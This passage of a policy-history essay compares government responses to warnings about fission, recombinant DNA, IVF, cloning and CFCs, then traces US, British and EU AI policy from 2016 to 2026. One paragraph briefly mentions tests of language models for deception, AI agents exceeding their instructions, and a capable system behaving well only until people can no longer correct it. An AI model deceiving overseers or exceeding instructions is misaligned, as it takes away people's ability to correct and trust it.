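| Nuclear fission | Bombs in fiction; most physicists thought the energy unusable | Szilard and other physicists | Discovery published, January 1939 | About 2 months (US Navy's offer of research money) | Under 4 months (German export ban); 7½ years (US law on atomic energy) |
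| Recombinant DNA | Engineered people and escaped germs; biologists were divided | Pollack, Berg and other biologists | Letter of July 1974 | About 3 months (NIH advisory committee) | 2 years (conditions on NIH money) |
| IVF in Britain | *Brave New World*; doctors were divided | Religious groups, doctors and some scientists | First birth, July 1978 | 4 years (Warnock inquiry) | 7 years (commercial surrogacy); 12 years (IVF and embryo research) |
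| Human cloning | Armies of copies; many biologists thought it impossible in mammals | Bioethicists and some biologists | Dolly announced, February 1997 | 1 day (Clinton's request for a report) | 9 days (US federal money); nearly 5 years (British ban) |
| CFCs | Safe and useful, to experts and public alike | Molina and Rowland | Paper of June 1974 | About 7 months (US task force) | Under 4 years (US spray cans); 13 years (Montreal Protocol) |

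Human cloning best supports the idea that a vivid fear speeds action. The objection to copying human beings was obvious to Clinton, and opinion polls soon found large majorities against it. Fear also mattered in 1939, although Szilard feared a German bomb rather than atomic energy in general. IVF is the clearest counter-example. Brave New World, one of the best-known dystopias in English literature, had already given people a frightening picture of reproduction in laboratories, but ministers still took four years to order an inquiry. CFCs brought no frightening image to mind, yet the United States restricted them in less than four years.

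The claim that fiction makes warnings easy to dismiss fits the years before a technology works. In 1971 Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, called talk about the social dangers of genetic engineering "premature and unrealistic". But it is hard to show that fiction caused such dismissals. Badash and colleagues argue that physicists discounted Wells's bombs because none of them believed an atom could break into large pieces. Wells's novel made the danger easier for Szilard to recognise. DuPont's chairman called the ozone theory science fiction even though there was no fiction about it.

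A familiar story can delay government action before a technology is shown to work, but it seems to hasten action afterwards. People had joked and worried about clones for decades, and when scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, the president took up the subject almost immediately. These opposite effects may be why people who study AI disagree about whether *Terminator* has helped or hurt.

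CFCs are the best evidence that cost and substitutes mattered, because governments treated two uses of the same chemicals so differently. The scientific theory and the public image were the same for hairspray and refrigerators, but Americans gave up CFC spray cans in under four years, while the world took 13 years to agree on cuts to other uses. Governments had a similar reason to ban blinding lasers in 1995, since the major powers could do without them.

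A rough comparison of four cases supports the same conclusion. It gives the time from the starting event to the first national law or treaty on the main activity or, for spray cans, to the American rule.

| | Little to give up | A lot to give up |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid image | Human cloning in Britain: nearly 5 years | IVF and embryo research in Britain: 12 years |
| Dull image | CFCs in American spray cans: under 4 years | CFCs in most other uses: 13 years |

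The wait more than doubles when people have a lot to lose (across the rows), while a vivid image makes about a year's difference (down the columns). The pattern is less clear if Clinton's order on federal money, which took nine days, counts as the first rule on cloning. A vivid image may do more to produce a first official response than to produce a law, because a president can order a report without taking anything from anyone.

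Fission fits the third explanation only in part. The bomb cost the United States about $2 billion, and experts disagreed for years about whether it would work. A government that weighed only cost and expert agreement would have waited. American officials did delay large spending until they had stronger British evidence, but they were also at war and thought Germany might build a bomb first. None of the three explanations includes the fear of falling behind a rival, which also helps explain China's AI plan of 2017.

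### Why five cases cannot settle it

The easiest objection is that these cases are famous partly because governments eventually acted. A fair sample would also include frightening technologies that never worked and warnings that officials ignored, many of which left little trace. Anyone who studies only the cases that ended in a law will learn little about what keeps laws from passing.

There are also too few cases to separate the possible causes. Human cloning had a frightening image, almost no industry behind it, and wide agreement that cloning a child would be dangerous with existing methods. Any or all of these could explain why Clinton acted quickly. Separating them would require another technology, from about the same time and in the same country, that was as frightening as cloning but that a large industry already depended on.

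The results also depend on the starting date. Measured from the announcement of Dolly, cloning had the fastest response of the five. But at a symposium in New York in 1957, Muller had described how to clone a person by putting the nucleus of one of their cells into a human egg. Measured from then, Clinton's response took 40 years and was the slowest. The response time for IVF rises from 4 years to 13 if the count begins with the fertilised eggs of 1969. For AI, the count could start with Good's essay of 1965, Bostrom's book of 2014 or ChatGPT.

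Finally, the governments had different tasks. American officials in 1939 were trying to develop a weapon, NIH was setting conditions on its own grants, and the negotiators in Montreal were asking whole industries to change. A government that quickly banned an export was not necessarily wiser than governments that were slow to agree on a treaty, because its task may simply have been easier.

### Two earlier searches for lessons

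People worried about AI had tried to learn from history before. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick how well policymakers had handled earlier problems that resembled general AI. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* gives six features that would make a past case informative:

1. The threat may become serious at a time that is hard to predict.
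2. The world has very little experience of it when it does.
3. A good outcome may require difficult coordination between countries.
4. Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

By these criteria, IVF and human cloning are poor guides to general AI because neither threatened the whole world. Recombinant DNA was new and might have caused an epidemic, but a few hundred specialists could coordinate their response. CFCs required global cooperation, but the damage built up slowly and scientists could measure it. Fission is the closest match because the discovery was sudden, the danger was global and leaders had strong reasons to care, and it is also the technology that governments did most to speed up.

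Sinick learned most from the financial crisis of 2008, which he studied through one book by the economist Alan Blinder. The crisis hurt many powerful people, who had reasons to prevent it but failed to see it coming or to work together. Officials had dismissed warnings from the regulator Brooksley Born. No agency was responsible for some of the risks, just as none in Washington was responsible for general AI in 2016. Sinick considered this case a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers would handle AI well.

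He rejected other comparisons. Smallpox had killed people for millennia before the campaign to eradicate it, so nobody had to prepare for an unfamiliar threat. Climate change was expected to fall mainly on poor countries, which gave most policymakers less personal reason to act. He had read only the first 100 pages of a book on CFCs. He thought governments might have acted with surprising speed, but noted that people disagreed about whether they had been quick enough. Muehlhauser and Sinick called their findings initial and drew no confident conclusion from them.

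For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa looked for cases in which people had tried to deal with a severe and complex problem decades ahead, without broad concern among scientists, experience of similar problems or any way to learn whether their efforts were working. He examined 20 leads, from Cold War civil defence to the preparations for the year 2000 computer bug, and found no clear example.

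Korzekwa scored each case out of 10 on seven criteria and took a weighted average. How far ahead people had acted counted for almost half, and the lack of feedback for almost a quarter. The cases averaged 5.6. For comparison, he gave Asilomar 5.7 and Szilard 7.24, and none of the new cases scored higher than Szilard. The new cases were usually weakest on lack of feedback. Even the people who prepared New Orleans for Hurricane Katrina had earlier hurricanes to learn from.

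The scores are rough. Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each case and stressed his uncertainty. His best new example, with a score of 7.11, was Alexander Fleming's warning in 1945 that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria. Korzekwa credited Fleming with a lead of more than 20 years, but doctors were already finding resistant staphylococci in hospital patients by 1947. Fleming had produced resistance in the laboratory, so he was warning about something he had observed.

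His failure to find a clear example is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because people rarely write histories of dangers that somebody quietly prevented, and half an hour's reading is more likely to turn up the famous cases. The search suggests that few people have tried to prepare for a distant danger with nothing to practise on, or that such attempts are hard to find, but it does not show that early preparation fails.

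AI Impacts offered two interpretations of the feedback result. Feedback may be more common than people expect, in which case those preparing for advanced AI will get some too. Or AI may be unusual, because the first serious failure of a system more capable than people could leave no chance to learn from it. Events since 2020 give some support to the first interpretation, as researchers can now test language models for deception and watch AI agents exceed their instructions, which nobody could do in 2016. Those tests are useful for current systems, but they cannot rule out that a more capable system would behave well only until people could no longer correct it.

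## From the first AI strategies to the response to ChatGPT

If early views of AI shaped later government policy, the same ideas should appear in that policy, and policy should change when officials' views do. American and British documents from 2016 to 2026 make it possible to check both.

### How a subject gets onto the agenda

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments take up some problems and leave others alone for years. His account, the multiple streams framework, starts from the observation that officials are short of time and often unsure what they want, so the most serious problem does not automatically get their attention. Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, used the framework to work out how governments might come to adopt policies on AI risk. It has four parts:

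1. People come to see some condition as a problem, meaning that they find it intolerable and think government could do something about it. Statistics can persuade them, and so can a focusing event.
2. Specialists develop solutions, often before anyone has asked for them. Most proposals die. The survivors are workable, affordable and acceptable to the politicians who would have to support them.
3. Politics makes a government more or less receptive, as the public mood shifts, interest groups apply pressure and elections bring in new people.
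4. Now and then a pressing problem, a ready solution and a receptive government coincide, which opens a policy window. An advocate, or "policy entrepreneur", has to connect the three before it closes. Bill Clinton made health care reform a priority in his 1992 campaign, but the window closed when his bill failed.

Beliefs matter throughout, because facts rarely settle what kind of problem something is. Perry and Uuk borrow the example of AIDS. More information can help officials learn how the disease spreads, but it can't settle whether to treat it as a medical, educational or moral issue. AlphaGo's victory in 2016 was similarly open to interpretation. Perry and Uuk count it as a focusing event, but nobody had been hurt, and in Washington and London it looked more like progress than a problem.

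The solutions available in 2016 were research funding, expert staff and monitoring. Nobody had worked out a rule for general AI, and Elon Musk still had none to propose when he spoke to US state governors a year later. Political conditions were also unfavourable, as Obama had three months left in office when his officials reported and voters were not pressing anyone to act. Perry and Uuk noted that few people have a reason to organise around a danger that seems remote and abstract. There was an opportunity to advance research and training, which had supporters, but hardly any to introduce controls on advanced AI.

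### What American officials paid attention to

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, used Kingdon's framework to study what American agencies wrote next. He started with the 66 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government listed as its key AI strategies, and dropped three. He read the other 63, about 2,300 pages in total, and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and issue frames they contained. He also calculated percentages for each document separately, so that a few very long reports would not dominate the results.

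Schiff found an ethics frame in 57 of the 63 documents, close behind innovation (59) and well ahead of geopolitics (37). But innovation was the most used frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in only 4.

Rivalry with other countries was more prominent in the evidence that officials cited. About 96 per cent of the focusing events and 84 per cent of the statistics concerned matters such as economic growth, technical advances and military competition. Accidents, scandals and unfair treatment made up the rest, although newspapers had covered wrongful arrests and crashes of self-driving cars. The warnings of Stephen Hawking and Musk were "hardly present".

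Ethical concerns also tended to get less attention in a document's proposals than in its introduction. Four kinds of solution made up 53 per cent of the total: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training. Schiff suggests that officials found some ethical demands, such as strict precautionary regulation, politically unacceptable, and did not know how to carry out others. In 2019 the Commerce Department doubted whether there was yet enough science to write ethics into technical standards. Agencies also kept to their usual work. The road safety agency knew what to do about vehicle safety, but no agency was responsible for dealing with inequality.

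This fits the White House's view in 2016 that superintelligence should have little impact on policy, but it does not show that the view caused the neglect. Agencies may have ignored Hawking because they thought he was wrong, or because none of them was responsible for what he feared, and they would have produced the same documents either way. Schiff also did all the labelling himself and left out Congress, where hearings and lobbying may have been different.

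### Britain's preference for regulating uses

The British record is clearer, because one policy carried over from paper to paper for five years. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces it to April 2018, when a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and decided that AI's real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The committee thought existing regulation was sufficient.

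In 2021 ministers published a national AI strategy. They continued to rely on existing regulators to regulate AI where people use it, but promised to review the alternatives. In July 2022 they asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, they confirmed that they would regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself". They acknowledged that large general-purpose models might not fit this approach, but thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action".

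This is the best direct evidence that an early view of AI outlasted the conditions that had made it reasonable. The policy, like the EU's 2021 proposal, suited narrow AI, but a general-purpose model does not fall within any particular regulator's remit. Tim Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee in 2018, complained in 2023 that the result would be "a complete failure to regulate AI development where there is no regulator".

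Ministers also wanted the policy to show investors that Britain, having left the EU, could regulate more lightly. Alarm among leaders was not enough to change policy either. In 2019 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would mean helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future", but no policy followed immediately.

Ministers who preferred to wait also had a respectable argument. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. A technology is easiest to steer when it is new, but people then know least about its effects. By the time they understand the effects, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Rishi Sunak, who became prime minister in October 2022, appealed to the lack of early knowledge when he asked how he could "write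 laws that make sense for something that we don't yet fully understand".

Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, gives an example of how an early rule can go wrong. A law that requires one round of tests before release would fit badly if future systems kept learning after they went on sale. But Kraus also warns that governments that wait may lack the institutions, agreements or time to respond.

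Collingridge's dilemma is therefore a reason to choose measures that reduce ignorance or are easy to reverse, rather than to do nothing. Such measures include hiring people who can test AI systems and making companies report what they are building. Britain could have started taking them in 2016, when MPs asked for a standing Commission on AI.

### What changed in 2023

By early 2023 ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users. It was an unusual focusing event because it was a popular product rather than a disaster. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that the number of articles about AI in the Swedish press rose sharply after ChatGPT's release. Articles about short-term risks increased most and those about long-term risks only modestly, while most articles made no real argument about risk.

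Advocates supplied that interpretation. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the largest models for six months. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and leading scientists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Few people advocating a policy get to meet a prime minister, but the same three executives, whose companies were selling AI, met Sunak that month and argued that Britain could lead an international summit.

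The views of local officials in the United States changed quickly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys that asked elected members of county, city and township governments the same questions, in spring 2022 (524 people) and spring 2023 (504).

| Local US officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI: all | 56% | 74% |
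| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Expect AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Expect it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 points in a year, and the gap between the parties halved. Hatz and colleagues could not rule out causes other than ChatGPT. They surveyed different people each time, but the second sample contained slightly more Republicans, which should have lowered support. More than half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 per cent thought it unlikely that their own government would have to make any in the next few years. The surveys show how opinion changed among working local politicians, who would not write national policy. Hatz and colleagues knew of only one earlier survey of American policymakers on AI, which also covered local officials and was mainly about uses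 such as driverless cars, so nothing comparable exists for members of Congress.

The number of AI bills in Congress did rise, from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, senators and witnesses discussed licences for AI developers, compulsory audits and a new federal regulator, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the senators to regulate AI. This fits Kingdon's framework well, because the problem was now widely recognised, specialists had proposals ready, and for a few months even the industry seemed willing to be regulated.

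Congress passed no general law on AI, so President Joe Biden issued an executive order in October 2023. It dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, among other subjects. It also required American companies to tell the government when they trained a system more advanced than any that then existed, and to report the results of their safety tests. In 2016 the White House had proposed relying on industry to volunteer such information.

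### Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

Sunak held his summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China and the United States both signed its declaration. Governments and companies also agreed to cooperate on testing new models and to support regular scientific reports on the risks. The Lords committee had suggested in 2018 that a global AI summit be held by the end of 2019. The proposal had therefore been available for five years before a prime minister took it up, much as Kingdon's theory would predict.

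Sunak also turned a government taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first state body of its kind. The taskforce had started earlier that year with £100 million and the mostly economic purpose of giving Britain its own AI capabilities and encouraging businesses to adopt the technology. In June Sunak moved its work towards safety and put it under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly warned against a race to build general AI. The institute's stated aim was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances.

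The institute was soon running its own tests on new models before their release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected such a government body to go "extraordinarily wrong", and was impressed by how fast it worked (Ritchie and colleagues). But the institute was not a regulator and depended on companies for access. Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

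### Retreat in 2024 and 2025

In February 2024 Sunak's government accepted that every country would eventually want some binding rules for the most capable models. The Labour Party went further, promising before the July election to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop them. Labour won but had not introduced a bill a year later. Ritchie and colleagues think ministers may have feared losing American investment. Peter Kyle, who in opposition had called Sunak "inaction man", became technology secretary and negotiated with companies that, he said, spent more on innovation than the whole British state. The new prime minister, Keir Starmer, wrote in January 2025 that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate". Soon afterwards the AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, though its work stayed much the same.

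The American reversal was more abrupt. Donald Trump repealed Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025 and replaced it with one intended to strengthen America's "global AI dominance". That summer his administration gave the American counterpart of Britain's institute a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), written by an opponent of broad regulation who had testified at several hearings, describes a similar change in Congress. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, almost exactly two years after senators had discussed licensing, the main subject was how to beat China. Altman now said that requiring official approval before release would be "disastrous".

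Many legislators seem not to have believed what the companies said they were building. Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, briefed more than 70 members of Britain's parliaments and assemblies between late 2024 and May 2025. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. A member of staff told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and that the recipes were not very good. One lawmaker assumed a company's board would stop any unacceptably dangerous project, because "that is what boards are for". Some lawmakers thought chief executives who warned of extinction were exaggerating to attract investment.

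*Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025) gives a similar account of Washington. It appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. An unnamed policy adviser told them in June 2025 that members of Congress, with some important exceptions, did not seem to believe AI companies that said they were working on superintelligence.

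Both accounts come from campaigners, and one anonymous adviser is weak evidence about 535 members of Congress. But campaigners had little reason to exaggerate how unfamiliar the subject still was to the people they had been lobbying. The disbelief was also less firm than it sounds. One in three of the politicians García Martínez met agreed to support a public statement that AI poses an extinction risk, although these were politicians who had been willing to meet. By March 2026 ControlAI (2026) had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and still thought most decision-makers were "in the dark". That month MPs from several parties proposed an amendment, which the group had helped to draft, to a cybersecurity bill, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026).

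### Trump's order of June 2026

In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration began to change its position. Officials had become more concerned about what the most advanced models could do in cyberattacks, and some spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. They drafted an order under which companies would give the government access to such models for up to 90 days before releasing them more widely. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

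Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled the signing, reportedly after calls from technology executives and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). He said he did not want the order to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). On 2 June he signed a version with a limit of 30 days. Participation is voluntary, and the text rules out compulsory licensing (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

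Even this was a considerable change. Trump's earlier orders had mostly dealt with deregulation and state laws, and none had given the federal government a part in assessing advanced systems (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, 2026). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House settled the details of the scheme in August but did not publish them. American companies do face some binding rules, because California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced systems, known as frontier models. In June, members of both parties in Congress circulated a draft that would temporarily override some state laws (Pillsbury, 2026).

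### Why similar beliefs led to different policies

In 2016 officials in Washington, London and Brussels all thought general AI was far off. By 2024 the EU had a binding law, Britain had a testing institute, and the United States had an executive order that was about to be revoked. Since officials in all three places had shared the same belief, it cannot explain why they chose differently.

Legal tradition explains much of the form each policy took. The Commission had a bill on product safety under negotiation, so lawmakers could add general-purpose models to it. British ministers were used to working through existing regulators. In the United States, Congress had failed for years to agree on a general privacy law, so presidents used executive orders, which a successor can cancel in a day. But legal traditions change too slowly to explain why American policy reversed twice between 2023 and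 2026.

The change of government in the United States in January 2025 clearly mattered. Kraus notes that many Republicans had come to see "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing policies on race, gender and misinformation. In Britain, by contrast, the party that won the 2024 election had promised stricter rules but did not introduce them. France proposed duties on general-purpose models in 2022 and opposed them in 2023, under the same president.

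France now had a company to protect. Mistral, a French start-up that builds such models, raised €105 million in June 2023. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs and an early ally of President Emmanuel Macron, warned that the AI Act "could kill Mistral". French officials had not become less impressed by AI. The cut from 90 days to 30 in Trump's order also shows industry's influence. But companies did not oppose every measure. Dozens, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had asked Congress to keep the American safety institute. Companies seem to have influenced how strict measures were more than whether they were adopted.

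Competition with China was the most popular argument against regulation in 2025. The rivalry can justify fewer rules if a government thinks they slow its companies down, but it can also justify closer supervision if the government worries about what an adversary might do with a stolen model. Biden restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and still issued his order on AI safety a year later.

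The events of 2026 are the best evidence that perceptions had some effect of their own. Trump was still president, the rivalry with China had not eased, and the industry was still lobbying. The main difference was that officials now saw a specific danger to banks and power grids. This put model testing back on the agenda but did not make it compulsory. This is a single case, and other things may have changed too, but it is hard to see why an administration so hostile to regulation would have drafted such an order without that concern.

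Expecting general AI soon does not seem to produce strict policy by itself either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Their median best guess for when general AI would arrive was 2032, and 40 per cent saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million or more people by 2050. The institute ran the survey with the Future of Life Institute and did not choose respondents at random, so these figures probably overstate the concern in government as a whole. Still, many respondents had worked in the Pentagon, the State Department or the White House, where the official view in 2016 was that general AI was "at least decades" away. During the survey period, the president signed an order that companies did not have to follow.

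Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm would object that this makes governments look too passive. In *How the State Built This AI Moment*, published in The New Atlantis in the summer of 2023, they rejected the idea that lawmakers had been struggling to catch up with technology. Governments had spent years funding AI research, offering tax breaks and writing national strategies, and had invited the industry to help. At least 26 of the 52 members of the EU's expert group on AI had ties to large technology companies. On this account, officials did act early on their beliefs, and most of them believed that AI would make their countries richer.

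Doezema and Frahm are right about the effort that went into promoting AI, but it left governments poorly equipped to test advanced models. When Sunak decided in 2023 that the British state should be able to do this, no department could. He had to set up a taskforce modelled on the emergency one that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and hire experts from the companies whose models it would test.
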